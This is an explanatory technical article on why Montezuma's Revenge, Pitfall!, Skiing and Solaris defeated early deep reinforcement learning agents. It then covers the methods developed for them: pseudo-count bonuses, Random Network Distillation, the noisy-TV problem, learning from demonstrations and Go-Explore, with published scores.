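# Hard-exploration Atari games before Agent57: Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and their solutions

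## Why these four games defeated early deep reinforcement learning

Games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, have been a standard test for reinforcement learning since 2013. In this branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Researchers run the games in the Arcade Learning Environment, an emulator that gives the agent the screen image, takes a joystick action in return, and reports each change in the score as the reward. The agent is not told the rules or what the image shows. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, give the reasons for using these games: they differ a good deal from one another, people find them challenging, and nobody designed them with a learning algorithm in mind.

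DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), introduced in 2013, was the first program to reach human level on a large share of Atari games. Its successors improved quickly, and *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports human-level play on 42 of 57 games. In that paper's comparison, DQN and four of its successors each averaged zero on Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders, keys and locked doors. Scores on Pitfall!, Skiing and Solaris also stayed far below human level, for reasons that differ from game to game.

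### How DQN learns

DQN chooses among at most 18 joystick actions once every four frames, or about 15 times a second. A neural network takes in the last four frames and gives a number for each action: an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes that action and plays well afterwards. Training moves the estimate for the chosen action towards a target:

r + γ · max q(s′, a′)

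Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new screen, and max q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action a′ on that screen. In this way the value of a reward spreads backwards, step by step, to the actions that led to it. Working out which earlier actions caused a later reward is called credit assignment. DQN trains on random samples from a replay memory of past play. It also clips every reward to −1, 0 or +1, so that the same training parameters can be used for games with very different scoring.

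The discount factor, γ, is a number just below 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each step it lies in the future. DQN used 0.99, so a reward 1,000 steps away, a little over a minute of play, kept 0.004% of its weight. At 0.997 it would keep 5%, and at 0.999, 37%. Machado and colleagues note that agents generally score better when they train on discounted rewards, even though the final score is not discounted. A factor very close to 1 also adds noise, because the agent's estimate of future reward then includes every unrelated reward along the way.

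An agent must also try actions that do not look best, or it will never find anything better than what it already does. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Sasikumar, 2017) defines exploration as deliberately passing over the best-looking action to gather information. DQN uses a simple method called epsilon-greedy exploration. The agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, except on a fraction of steps (epsilon), when it picks an action at random. DQN starts with fully random play and lowers epsilon to 0.1 over roughly the first million frames. The random actions test small variations on what the agent already does, but they very rarely add up to a long, purposeful sequence.

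### Scores, sticky actions and the human benchmark

An Atari game always starts in the same state and contains no randomness, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of moves. Early studies guarded against this by opening each test game with up to 30 idle steps ("no-ops"). Machado and colleagues recommend a stronger rule called sticky actions. Under this rule, the game repeats the previous action with probability 0.25, whatever the agent has just chosen, so a memorised sequence soon goes wrong.

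In this literature, a game usually counts as solved when an agent beats the average human score, which is the mean score of the human testers used for the benchmark. This is a modest standard. For the original DQN comparison, DeepMind's tester had about two hours of practice on each game. The average human score on Montezuma's Revenge is 4,753, while the human record is about 1.2 million, roughly 250 times as high. A perfect game of Pitfall! scores 114,000 points, nearly 18 times the average human score.

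The random, human and first DQN figures below are from *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* and use no-op starts. The last column shows DQN's results after 200 million frames of training with sticky actions, from *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016).

| Game | Random play | Average human | DQN, no-op starts | DQN, sticky actions |
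|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Pitfall! | −229 | 6,464 | −286 | −84 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −13,062 | −26,402 |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 3,483 | 806 |

On a scale where random play is 0% and the average human is 100%, DQN's no-op scores are 0% on Montezuma's Revenge, −1% on Pitfall!, 32% on Skiing and 20% on Solaris. Sticky actions don't explain the much worse Skiing score in the last column, since Bellemare and colleagues got −27,973 without them. Differences in training and measurement between studies can evidently matter more than sticky actions. The human scores also depend on the protocol. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) uses "human starts", in which each test begins partway through a game that a person played, and reports human scores of 4,182 on Montezuma's Revenge and −3,687 on Skiing.

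Bellemare and colleagues also sorted the Atari games by how hard they are to explore. They call a game easy if local exploration, such as epsilon-greedy, is enough to find a high-scoring way to play, and hard if it is not. They then split the hard games by whether rewards are dense or sparse. In the sparse games, the score changes so rarely that an agent playing at random almost never sees a change it can learn from. Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Solaris are among the seven hard games with sparse rewards, while Skiing is listed as easy. They describe the taxonomy as rough, and it covers only exploration, so every agent can still fail at a game listed as easy.

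### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through a pyramid of 24 rooms, the first of three such levels. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, describe the route to the first reward, a key in the starting room. The explorer has to climb down two ladders, cross the room using a hanging platform, jump over a rolling skull and climb another ladder. He then has to carry the key almost back to where he started, where it will open either of two doors. Nothing on the way to the key changes the score, and a mistimed jump or a fall costs a life.

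*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) puts the route to the key at about 70 decisions. With 18 actions available at each decision, there are around 10^88 possible sequences of that length. A great many of them reach the key, so the odds of finding it by chance are much better than 1 in 10^88. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) reports that a random agent finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and gets out of the room once every few million.

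Hosu and Rebedea attribute DQN's score of zero to epsilon-greedy exploration, which they say makes learning "virtually impossible" here. A person on a ladder presses only up and down, but the agent has to discover that the other 16 actions are useless there. The agent also receives no penalty for standing still, so its replay memory can fill up with experience that teaches it nothing. Burda and colleagues are less sure that exploration is to blame, because random play does reach the key.

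Scale explains much of the difficulty of reaching the first key, but not that of the rest of the level, which helps to reconcile the two views. DQN acts mostly at random for its first million frames, or 250,000 decisions, in which it can expect to reach about one key at best. Its replay memory holds a million steps, and it samples 32 of them after every four actions, so a single rewarded step will be sampled about eight times before newer experience overwrites it. By then the agent is following its own estimates nine times out of ten, though it has had almost nothing to learn them from. With far more experience, an agent that Burda and colleagues trained on nearly two billion frames, with no special exploration method, averaged 2,497 points.

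Level one has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. The last two doors stand one behind the other on the way to the final room, so a player must arrive there with two keys to finish the level. That leaves at most two keys for the other four doors, which are easier to find. Opening any of those four earns points immediately, so an agent that opens every door it can will have no key left for the end of the level. Researchers call this a deceptive reward, because it draws the agent away from the behaviour that would score most in the long run.

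According to Lintunen and Machado, an agent needs at least three of the keys and must visit at least 15 of the 24 rooms to pass the level. The benefit of saving a key therefore comes many rooms after the agent decides to save it, and a discount factor of 0.99 reduces that benefit to almost nothing. Burda and colleagues found that even their agent, which received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, saved the keys only rarely and by accident.

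Memory is also a problem. The screen shows how many keys the explorer is carrying, but not which doors he has opened elsewhere or where he found the keys. DQN receives only the last four frames, about a quarter of a second of play, so it cannot track either.

### Pitfall!

In Pitfall! the player has 20 minutes to explore a jungle of 255 connected screens. The only positive rewards are 32 treasures, worth 2,000 to 5,000 points each. The nearest treasure is several screens from the start, but penalties are much closer. The player loses points for as long as a rolling log touches them, and loses 100 points for falling down a hole. Other hazards, such as crocodiles and quicksand, take a life.

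Random play in *Pitfall!* scores −229, so an agent at the start of training meets many penalties and no reward. It can learn from this to avoid anything that might lose points. Two of the agents in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* scored exactly 0.0, as did *Rainbow* (2017), which combined several improvements to DQN. An agent can score zero, 229 points better than random play, by avoiding every hazard and treasure. To do better, it would have to risk further penalties to reach a treasure it has never seen.

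In Pitfall!, an agent can learn the necessary movements, but it must use them to cross a long series of screens before it receives any reward. Lintunen and Machado trained an agent, Wayfarer, that learned to cross a deadly puddle, leap over holes, climb back out after a fall and travel underground, all within the first fifth of its training. Its average score was still −3. They know of no agent that learns from a single running copy of the game and has ever achieved a positive score.

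Two features of the display make the search harder. Many screens are built from the same few trees, holes and pools, so an agent may not be able to work out where it is in the jungle from the picture alone. The clock changes every second, so the same place looks slightly different each time the agent returns. Any method that rewards an agent for seeing something new must not mistake a distant screen for a familiar one or a new time on the clock for a discovery.

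### Skiing

Skiing is hard because its penalties are delayed, not because its reward is hidden. The skier goes down a slope and should pass through each of 20 gates. The score is the negative of the time in hundredths of a second, so the average human score of −4,337 corresponds to about 43 seconds. Each missed gate adds five seconds to the time, which lowers the score by 500 points. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2021) explains that the game applies the penalties for all missed gates together at the end of the run.

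In Skiing, an agent passes through some gates and misses others from its first attempts, which is presumably why Bellemare and colleagues counted the game as easy to explore. The hard part is connecting the final penalty with the turns that caused it. A gate missed near the start of a 43-second run comes some 600 decisions before the end, so at a discount factor of 0.99 the penalty keeps only about 0.2% of its weight. The penalty also comes as a single total, so the agent cannot tell from it which gates it missed.

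Reward clipping further handicaps DQN. A final penalty of 5,000 points counts as −1, the same as an ordinary time penalty, so the agent receives the same penalty for missing ten gates as for missing one. It can learn only to finish quickly, which it does fastest by skiing past the gates. The best Skiing score in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, −8,857, is about what a 30-second run with twelve missed gates would produce.

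Raposo and colleagues tested the credit-assignment explanation fairly directly. To IMPALA, an existing agent that fails on Skiing, they added a network that learns which earlier states predict a later reward. The agent then received credit in those earlier states, without waiting for the end of the run. It reached human level with no new exploration method, although results varied considerably between training runs. Wayfarer's results also support the credit-assignment explanation. It explores well enough to average 4,187 on Montezuma's Revenge, but with a discount factor of 0.99 it scores −29,709 on Skiing, far worse than random play.

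### Solaris

Solaris is a space game with much more to manage than most Atari games. The player searches for a lost planet in a galaxy of 16 quadrants, each divided into 48 sectors. The player chooses the next sector on a map screen, flies there, fights whatever the ship meets, and must find friendly planets to refuel before the tank runs dry. The same joystick movement shifts a cursor on the map and steers the ship in flight. The consequences of a bad route may appear only several battles later, when the ship runs out of fuel.

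Bellemare and colleagues put Solaris among the hard games with sparse rewards but give no reason specific to the game. The label fits Solaris less well than Montezuma's Revenge or Pitfall!, because random play earns 1,236 points, which gives an agent rewards to learn from at the start. A plausible explanation is that points for shooting nearby enemies are easy to earn, while higher scores depend on navigation and fuel, which random actions handle very badly. If so, Solaris poses problems of both exploration and credit assignment, and none of these studies separates the two.

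The scores do not settle the question either. *Rainbow* reports 3,560, barely more than DQN's score. Burda and colleagues list an earlier result of 12,380, just above the average human score, from a 2017 agent that explored by adding random noise to its network's weights. *Rainbow* used the same technique as one of its components but scored less than a third as much.

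## Rewarding the agent for unfamiliar states: visit counts and Random Network Distillation

Random play in Montezuma's Revenge reaches the first key so rarely that DQN has almost nothing to learn from in between. One remedy is to pay the agent an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Researchers call this an intrinsic reward, or exploration bonus, and call the reward from the game's own score extrinsic. The agent trains on a weighted sum:

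r = r_extrinsic + β · r_intrinsic

Here β sets the weight of the bonus. The bonus should be large in a state the agent has hardly seen and shrink as the state becomes familiar. The methods differ mainly in how they measure familiarity.

### From visit counts to pseudo-counts

The simplest measure of a state's familiarity is the number of times the agent has visited it. In a small maze, a program can keep a table of these counts and give the agent a bonus proportional to 1/√N for reaching a state it has visited N times. The uncertainty in an average of N observations also shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus reflects how uncertain the agent's estimates for that state are. For small problems like this, there is a proven limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best possible play.

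Raw visit counts fail on Atari because almost no screen recurs exactly. If a skull has rolled one pixel further, or the clock in Pitfall! has moved on a second, the program treats the screen as new and gives it a count of zero. Nearly every screen then earns the same maximum bonus, so the bonus can't guide the agent toward unfamiliar states. The agent needs a count that treats similar screens as partly the same.

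Bellemare and colleagues derive such a count from a density model, a program that learns from the screens seen so far and assigns a probability to any screen. Let ρ be the probability the model gives a screen now, and ρ′ the probability it would give the same screen after seeing it once more. If the model were simply counting, with N visits to that screen among n observations, then:

ρ = N / n  and  ρ′ = (N + 1) / (n + 1)

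The model supplies ρ and ρ′, which leaves two equations with two unknowns. Substituting n = N/ρ into the second equation and solving for N gives the pseudo-count:

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

A counting model gives a state seen once in 100 observations a probability of 1/100, which rises to 2/101 after one more visit. The numerator of the pseudo-count is then 1/100 × 99/101, or 99/10,100. The denominator is 2/101 − 1/100, which is also 99/10,100, so the pseudo-count is 1, matching the actual count. With a model that generalises, a screen the agent has never seen can still have a pseudo-count well above zero if it resembles familiar ones. A screen unlike any of them has a pseudo-count near zero, because one viewing multiplies its tiny probability many times over.

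The 2016 density model, CTS, is crude but learns very quickly. It shrinks the screen to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey, predicts each pixel from up to four neighbours above and to the left, and multiplies the resulting probabilities together. Bellemare and colleagues tried it on Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in proportion to actual visits. Because it was only a fraction of the true count, it is better read as a measure of relative familiarity than as a number of visits.

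Their bonus was:

0.05 / √(N + 0.01)

The 0.01 prevents division by zero. A pseudo-count of 0 earns a bonus of 0.5, a count of 1 earns about 0.05, and a count of 100 about 0.005. DQN's reward clipping reduces the reward for a key to 1, so a completely new screen earns half as much as a key.

### What the count-based bonus achieved

Bellemare and colleagues added the bonus to Double DQN, a variant of DQN that reduces its tendency to overestimate values. After 50 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the bonus had explored 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, while the same agent without it had seen two. With the bonus, the agent's average score was 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames. The best run consistently reached 6,600 points, well above the average human score, but the average over all runs stayed below the human average.

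This result also depended on a change to DQN's training target. DQN passes the value of a reward back one step at a time, so a bonus can fade before its value has travelled far. Bellemare and colleagues therefore mixed the usual target with the Monte Carlo return, the discounted total reward that the agent went on to receive. Without this change, the agent still explored more than one with no bonus, but its performance soon deteriorated.

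In *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested the exploration bonus and the Monte Carlo return separately and together. On the hardest games with sparse rewards, neither gave a significant benefit alone, but the combination produced rapid progress. Some of the apparent improvement in exploration therefore came from better credit assignment.

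The same study replaced CTS with a small version of PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts an image one pixel at a time. This needed an adjustment, because the theory of pseudo-counts assumes that a model learns less and less from each new screen. The network trained best at a constant learning rate, so it never settled down in this way. Ostrovski and colleagues took the gain in log-probability from seeing a screen once more, log ρ′ − log ρ, set any negative value to zero, and scaled it down as the number of screens, n, increased:

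N = 1 / (exp(0.1 · gain / √n) − 1)

PixelCNN's best score was higher than CTS's in 52 of 57 games, but on Montezuma's Revenge it scored 2,514 against 3,706 for CTS. On Solaris it scored 5,502 against 2,864, still less than half the average human score. Both agents scored 0 on Pitfall!. Ostrovski and colleagues also strengthened the bonus by raising the 0.1 in their formula to 1 or 10. The best run on Montezuma's Revenge then peaked at 6,600, the same figure as in 2016, but stronger bonuses could also make training less stable.

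Because the network never stopped learning, some places gave a small bonus indefinitely. The agent routinely returned to one side of a room containing a torch, although this earned no points.

### How Random Network Distillation works

Pseudo-counts need a density model that can be evaluated and updated at every step, which is awkward when hundreds of copies of a game run in parallel. Burda and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, proposed a cheaper measure of familiarity in 2018. Random Network Distillation (RND) uses two neural networks and works as follows:

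1. Before training starts, the program creates a target network with random weights and freezes it. This network turns each screen into a list of numbers. The numbers mean nothing, but the same screen always produces the same list.
2. A second network, the predictor, receives the same screen and tries to produce the same list.
3. As the agent plays, training adjusts the predictor to reduce its error on the screens the agent visits.
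4. The squared difference between the two lists is the agent's bonus for reaching that screen.

Neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the bonus is low for familiar screens and high for new ones. This would fail if the predictor learned to copy the target perfectly, because even screens the agent had never seen would then give no bonus. Burda and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, and its error on new images of that digit fell as the digit's share of the training images rose. Under ordinary training, the predictor's error evidently remained a useful sign of novelty.

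Random Network Distillation normalises both the pixel values and the bonus to keep them in a usable range. The frozen target network cannot adapt to the look of a particular game, so the program subtracts each pixel's running average, divides by its standard deviation and limits the result to between −5 and 5. An agent playing at random supplies the first averages. The program also divides the bonus by a running standard deviation of the intrinsic returns, because raw prediction errors vary widely between games and over the course of training.

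RND trains its agent with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that directly adjusts the probabilities of actions. PPO also needs an estimate of future reward. RND's network makes two estimates, one for the game's score and one for the bonus, and adds them together. Making two estimates allows the one for the score to stop at "game over" while the one for the bonus continues into the next game.

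If the intrinsic and extrinsic estimates both stopped when the agent died, the agent would lose every future bonus by dying, which could make it too cautious to attempt a difficult jump into a new room. When the intrinsic estimate continues past death, the main penalty for dying is having to cross familiar rooms again. The extrinsic estimate has to stop at death, because otherwise the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat the cycle.

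In experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, letting the estimate of future intrinsic reward continue past the end of an episode helped the agent find more rooms but made little difference to its average score. Raising the discount factor for extrinsic rewards from 0.99 to 0.999, while leaving it at 0.99 for intrinsic rewards, improved the score more. This fits the game's long delays between actions and rewards.

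The bonus can also drive exploration by itself. Without access to the score, agents reached 6,700 points in their best game in four out of five runs, and one run explored 21 rooms. They had to pick up keys and open doors to reach new rooms, which also earned them points.

### RND's scores and failures

The main comparison used sticky actions and 1.97 billion frames per run, nearly ten times the usual 200 million. Burda and colleagues compared RND with PPO trained without a bonus on six games, which did not include Skiing. These are the results for the three games that concern us here:

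| Game | PPO, no bonus | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |

As far as the researchers knew, RND was the first method to beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The bonus did not improve results on the other two games, and in Pitfall! the agent found no treasure.

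Two other experiments, separate from the one that produced the 8,152, reached higher scores. The first ran 1,024 copies of the game in parallel, for a total of about 16 billion frames per run. The average score at the end of training was 10,070, and the best run averaged 14,415. In its own account of the work, OpenAI reports nine runs, each of which found 20 to 22 rooms.

The second experiment used only 32 copies but trained for longer than originally planned, reaching 1.6 billion frames and an average score of 7,570. One of its ten runs visited all 24 rooms and passed the first level once, in a game that scored 17,500. That score comes from the best game of the best run, so it is a poor measure of how well RND usually plays.

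Once the RND agent had collected all the rewards it could reach reliably, it often began playing with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge it jumped back and forth over a rolling skull, moved between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Its behavior in Pitfall! was similar. Burda and colleagues suggest that such states are hard to reach and survive, so they remain rare in the agent's experience and it keeps receiving a bonus for them.

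"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" concludes that RND can handle short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object or avoid it, but not long-term plans, such as saving keys for the final doors. Scores also varied widely between runs, partly because an early choice, such as going left or right from the first room, could affect the rest of the run. According to OpenAI, seemingly small details of the code determined whether an agent never left the first room or could pass the level.

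### The noisy-TV problem

Many earlier curiosity methods had the agent predict what would happen next and rewarded it for being wrong. This works when the errors come from inexperience, but if they come from chance, the agent can keep earning the bonus forever without learning anything. The standard example is a television showing static, which the agent keeps watching because it can never predict the next picture. OpenAI reproduced the problem by putting an agent in a virtual maze with a television that played random channels.

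Sticky actions in Montezuma's Revenge can have the same effect as the noisy television. Burda and colleagues built an alternative to RND that differed only in its prediction task. Its predictor received the current screen and the agent's action, and had to predict the target network's output for the next screen. When the agent stood close to the edge of a room, whether it crossed on the next step could depend on whether the game randomly repeated the previous action, so the predictor could not learn which room the next screen would show, however long it trained.

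The rival agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. It averaged 400 points, compared with 8,152 for RND and 2,497 for PPO without a bonus.

RND avoids this problem because its predictor takes as input the screen that has actually appeared. The correct output for each screen is fixed, so both rooms become familiar after enough visits. OpenAI's description of RND as "immune to the noisy-TV problem" is too strong, because RND may keep rewarding the agent for unfamiliar screens if a source of noise produces a different picture every time.

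Hou, An and Du (2025) provide evidence of this weakness in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. They used Mountain Car, a simple driving task, and added an action that could replace the agent's observation with random numbers. RND's coverage of the possible states fell from 45.5% to 28.0% when this noise was added.

Their own method, Learning Progress Monitoring, rewards the agent for improvements in prediction. One network predicts the next observation. A second network estimates how large the first one's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is the difference between the two on a logarithmic scale:

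bonus = expected log error before the update − log error now

The bonus is positive while the agent is learning how a new room works, because the error falls. It is close to zero when the agent watches static, because the error is large both before and after the update. The idea of rewarding progress is much older, but Burda and colleagues had thought earlier versions required too much computation to run at a large scale.

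In Mountain Car, the new method covered 76.5% of the states without noise and 67.0% with it. Of the six methods compared with it, four covered more without noise, but none did with noise. In a three-room maze with 2,176 states, it visited 1,347.6 states on average across one noise-free and two noisy versions, 7.6% more than the next best method. Hou and colleagues also modified several Atari games so that doing nothing replaced the screen with a random photograph. The method's score fell by 3.9% on Space Invaders and 4.7% on Up'n Down, and rose by 0.3% on Ms. Pac-Man.

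On Montezuma's Revenge, Learning Progress Monitoring began to score meaningfully within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million in the same test. This does not show that Learning Progress Monitoring can beat the final score RND reached with much longer training.

### Testing the bonuses on the same agent

The scores reported for these bonuses are hard to compare, because each was tested with a different learning algorithm and amount of training. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues removed those differences in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) by adding several bonuses to the same agent, a version of Rainbow. They trained every version for 200 million frames with sticky actions and tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge. The CTS pseudo-count of 2016 scored about 5,000 on that game, as much as the newer methods.

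*On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021), a fuller version of the study, gives scores for all four games. It includes the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which rewards errors in predicting the next screen but is designed to ignore whatever the agent's actions do not influence, and NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the network's weights and gives no bonus.

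| Exploration method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Skiing | Solaris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy only | 780 | −5.3 | −24,988 | 1,793 |
| CTS pseudo-count | 5,028 | −6.5 | −27,801 | 1,623 |
| PixelCNN pseudo-count | 4,652 | −11.4 | −29,095 | 1,252 |
| ICM | 2,796 | −35.9 | −28,781 | 1,470 |
| RND | 5,199 | −1.8 | −28,679 | 1,684 |
| NoisyNets | 2,435 | −15.7 | −29,614 | 3,025 |

On Montezuma's Revenge the bonuses clearly work, since the best of them score more than six times as much as epsilon-greedy exploration. But RND's lead over the CTS pseudo-count is tiny, and results in this game vary greatly between runs. The learning algorithm seems to have mattered more. At 100 million frames, the CTS bonus scored 5,119 with Rainbow and 3,439 in the original experiments with Double DQN.

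The gains did not carry over to the other three games. No method scored above zero on Pitfall!, and every bonus did worse than epsilon-greedy exploration on Skiing and Solaris. The Skiing result is unsurprising if the game's main difficulty is credit assignment, because finding new screens does not help the agent learn which gates it missed. Across 60 Atari games, the bonuses improved a few scores and reduced others by roughly as much. An agent with a bonus is no longer trained only to score points, which can lower its score in games that need little exploration.

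Taïga and colleagues tested whether tuning on Montezuma's Revenge had caused this pattern by retuning the CTS and RND bonuses on five other games, but the benefits outside Montezuma's Revenge remained limited. When they extended training to one billion frames, most scores on the hard games with sparse rewards levelled off or fell, and only RND on Montezuma's Revenge improved. Once an agent stops making progress, its bonus can fade, leaving little reward for exploring further.

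The benchmark is less conclusive about RND as a complete method. Taïga and colleagues tested its prediction-error bonus without the original work's other techniques, such as separate value estimates. They also kept the discount factor at 0.99, although RND had done much better with 0.999 for extrinsic rewards. Rainbow may also have made the bonuses look weaker than they would with a simpler agent. It replays surprising experiences more often, so it can learn from a rare reward without a bonus to bring the agent back to it.

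## Saving states and returning to them: demonstrations and Go-Explore

An agent with an exploration bonus still begins every game in the first room and has to play its way back to wherever it last found something new. In 2018, some researchers tried to avoid this by giving the agent a recording of human play to learn from. Others had a program save the game at each new place and continue from there.

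### Learning a demonstration backwards

In July 2018, OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma’s Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) announced an agent that had scored 74,500 points, more than any earlier published result. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, describe how they trained it. They first recorded one game, using a tool that let them rewind and correct their mistakes. The agent then learned the recording from back to front, by what they call the backward algorithm:

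1. The program loads a saved emulator state from near the end of the demonstration. Resuming play from a saved point in this way is called state restoring.
2. The agent plays on from there, and PPO, the learning algorithm that RND also uses, trains it on the game's score.
3. Once the agent regularly scores at least as much as the demonstration did from that point, the program moves the start a little earlier.
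4. The process repeats until the agent can play from the beginning.

Each new stretch is short and leads into a part of the game that the agent can already play, so random actions have a fair chance of getting the agent through it. The agent is trained with PPO to maximize its score rather than to imitate the recording, so it can also improve on the demonstration. The demonstration scored 71,500 points, and the agent's high score was 74,500.

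But the agent had learned something close to one particular playthrough. When Salimans and Chen perturbed its play, its average score fell to 10,000. They noticed that the same disturbance also lowered human scores, but by less. The method also worked much worse on Pitfall!.

Other agents of the time learned from recordings of expert players or from YouTube videos. In the expert recordings of Montezuma's Revenge, players scored 32,300 to 34,900 points. Learning from humans clearly helped on Pitfall!, where every exploration bonus had failed. According to *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019), the only earlier agents to score above zero on Pitfall! had either learned from human demonstrations or played a fully deterministic version of the game.

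With a demonstration, a person does the exploring. Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues developed at Uber AI Labs, searches for the demonstrations itself.

### Detachment and derailment

Go-Explore is designed to address problems with exploration bonuses. The first, detachment, is that the agent loses track of promising places. Suppose an agent starts each game between two mazes. The bonus draws it halfway through the western maze, but then a few random moves take it east, where it finds many new states and explores the whole maze. It has already used up the bonus along the path to the western frontier, so nothing draws it back. Its network may also have forgotten the route while learning the eastern maze. Letting the bonus grow back over time would not necessarily help, because the same thing could happen again.

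Derailment happens when random moves prevent the agent from returning to a place it has already found. Most agents add some randomness to every step, including those through familiar rooms. If each action has a 1% chance of killing the agent, it completes a route of 100 actions 37% of the time, but a route of 500 actions only 0.7% of the time. Reducing the randomness makes the return more reliable, but the agent then explores very little once it arrives.

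Ecoffet and colleagues present both problems as hypotheses. The most direct evidence for derailment comes from a later experiment outside Atari, in which a simulated robot arm had to put an object on a shelf. In *First return, then explore* (2021), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues gave one agent a count-based bonus and the same description of states that Go-Explore used. It earned no reward in 50 times as many frames as Go-Explore's search needed. The agent discovered how to grip the object but could not reliably repeat the grip. In 18 of 20 runs, it recorded at least ten times as many visits to states where it touched the object as to states where it gripped the object from both sides, although the rarer states carried a larger bonus.

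### How Go-Explore works

Go-Explore separates returning from exploring. The 2019 version searches as follows:

1. The program converts the screen to grey and shrinks it to 11 by 8 pixels with eight levels of brightness. Screens that become identical belong to the same "cell".
2. An archive holds one entry per cell: a saved emulator state, the actions that led there, their number, and the score so far. At first it contains only the start of the game.
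3. The program picks a cell at random, favouring those that it has rarely visited or that recently led to something new.
4. It restores that cell's saved state.
5. It takes 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that the character keeps moving in one direction for a while.
6. It adds any new cells to the archive. If it has reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, the new route replaces the old one. It then returns to step 3.

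This search uses no neural network. In the 2021 version, the probability of choosing a cell is proportional to 1/√(C + 1), where C counts how often exploration has passed through it. Count-based bonuses use nearly the same formula to set a reward that the agent must learn to pursue, but Go-Explore uses it only to choose a starting cell, whose saved state the emulator then restores.

The search produces a sequence of actions that works only if the game unfolds identically every time. A second phase, robustification, uses such sequences to train an agent that can handle randomness. It applies the backward algorithm, with Go-Explore's sequences in place of human demonstrations, and trains a network with sticky actions and up to 30 idle steps at the start. With a single sequence, only 40% of robustification attempts succeeded. When Ecoffet and colleagues supplied ten sequences from separate searches,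 all five attempts succeeded.

### Scores from 2018 to 2021

Uber announced Go-Explore in November 2018, before there was a paper. The announcement, *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Stanley and Clune, 2018), gave the best previous average score on Montezuma's Revenge as 11,347. Its Go-Explore results came from tests with idle starts but no sticky actions. Irpan (2018) objected that the comparison was unfair because the earlier record used sticky actions, and suggested retraining with them. The 2019 paper did so, and its scores replace those in the announcement.

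Without any game-specific information, the 2019 agents averaged 43,763 points on Montezuma's Revenge. They passed the first level in 99.8% of games, while the best RND run had passed it once. The search itself had found a way through the level in 57 of 100 runs. In 51 of those 57, the highest-scoring route exploited a bug that leaves the explorer in the treasure room at the end of a level, where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. Ecoffet and colleagues removed these routes before training the final agents.

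On Pitfall!, the same search reached 22 screens but found no treasure, probably because the program put similar-looking places into one cell and stopped treating them as new.

Ecoffet and colleagues then tried cells based on domain knowledge. Each cell recorded the character's position and room number instead of a shrunken picture and, for Montezuma's Revenge, also the level and the keys in hand. Small hand-written programs read this information from the screen. This helps with the deceptive rewards described earlier, because having a key and having spent it now count as different cells, so a route that opens a door for quick points can't overwrite the route that keeps the key. The final network still received only the screen as input.

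The 2021 study, published in *Nature*, made the cells adapt to each game. At intervals, the program tries different resolutions on a sample of recent screens and keeps the one with the highest value of:

evenness / √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

Here n is the number of cells a resolution produces, T is a target for n, and evenness measures how equally the screens are spread over the cells. A resolution scores badly if it puts all the screens in one cell or gives each screen its own cell.

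The table gives average scores for the final agents, all tested with sticky actions. The 2021 figures are those of the preprint.

| Version | Basis of the cells | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Shrunken screen | 43,763 | No treasure found |
| 2019 | Domain knowledge | 666,474 | 59,494 |
| 2021 | Shrunken screen | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| 2021 | Domain knowledge | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
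| Average human | | 4,753 | 6,464 |

Adaptive cells made almost no difference on Montezuma's Revenge but raised the score on Pitfall! from zero to slightly above the human average. Some later work quotes 6,945 for Pitfall!, which is the average score of the best routes the search found in a deterministic game. The agents tested with sticky actions scored 6,954.

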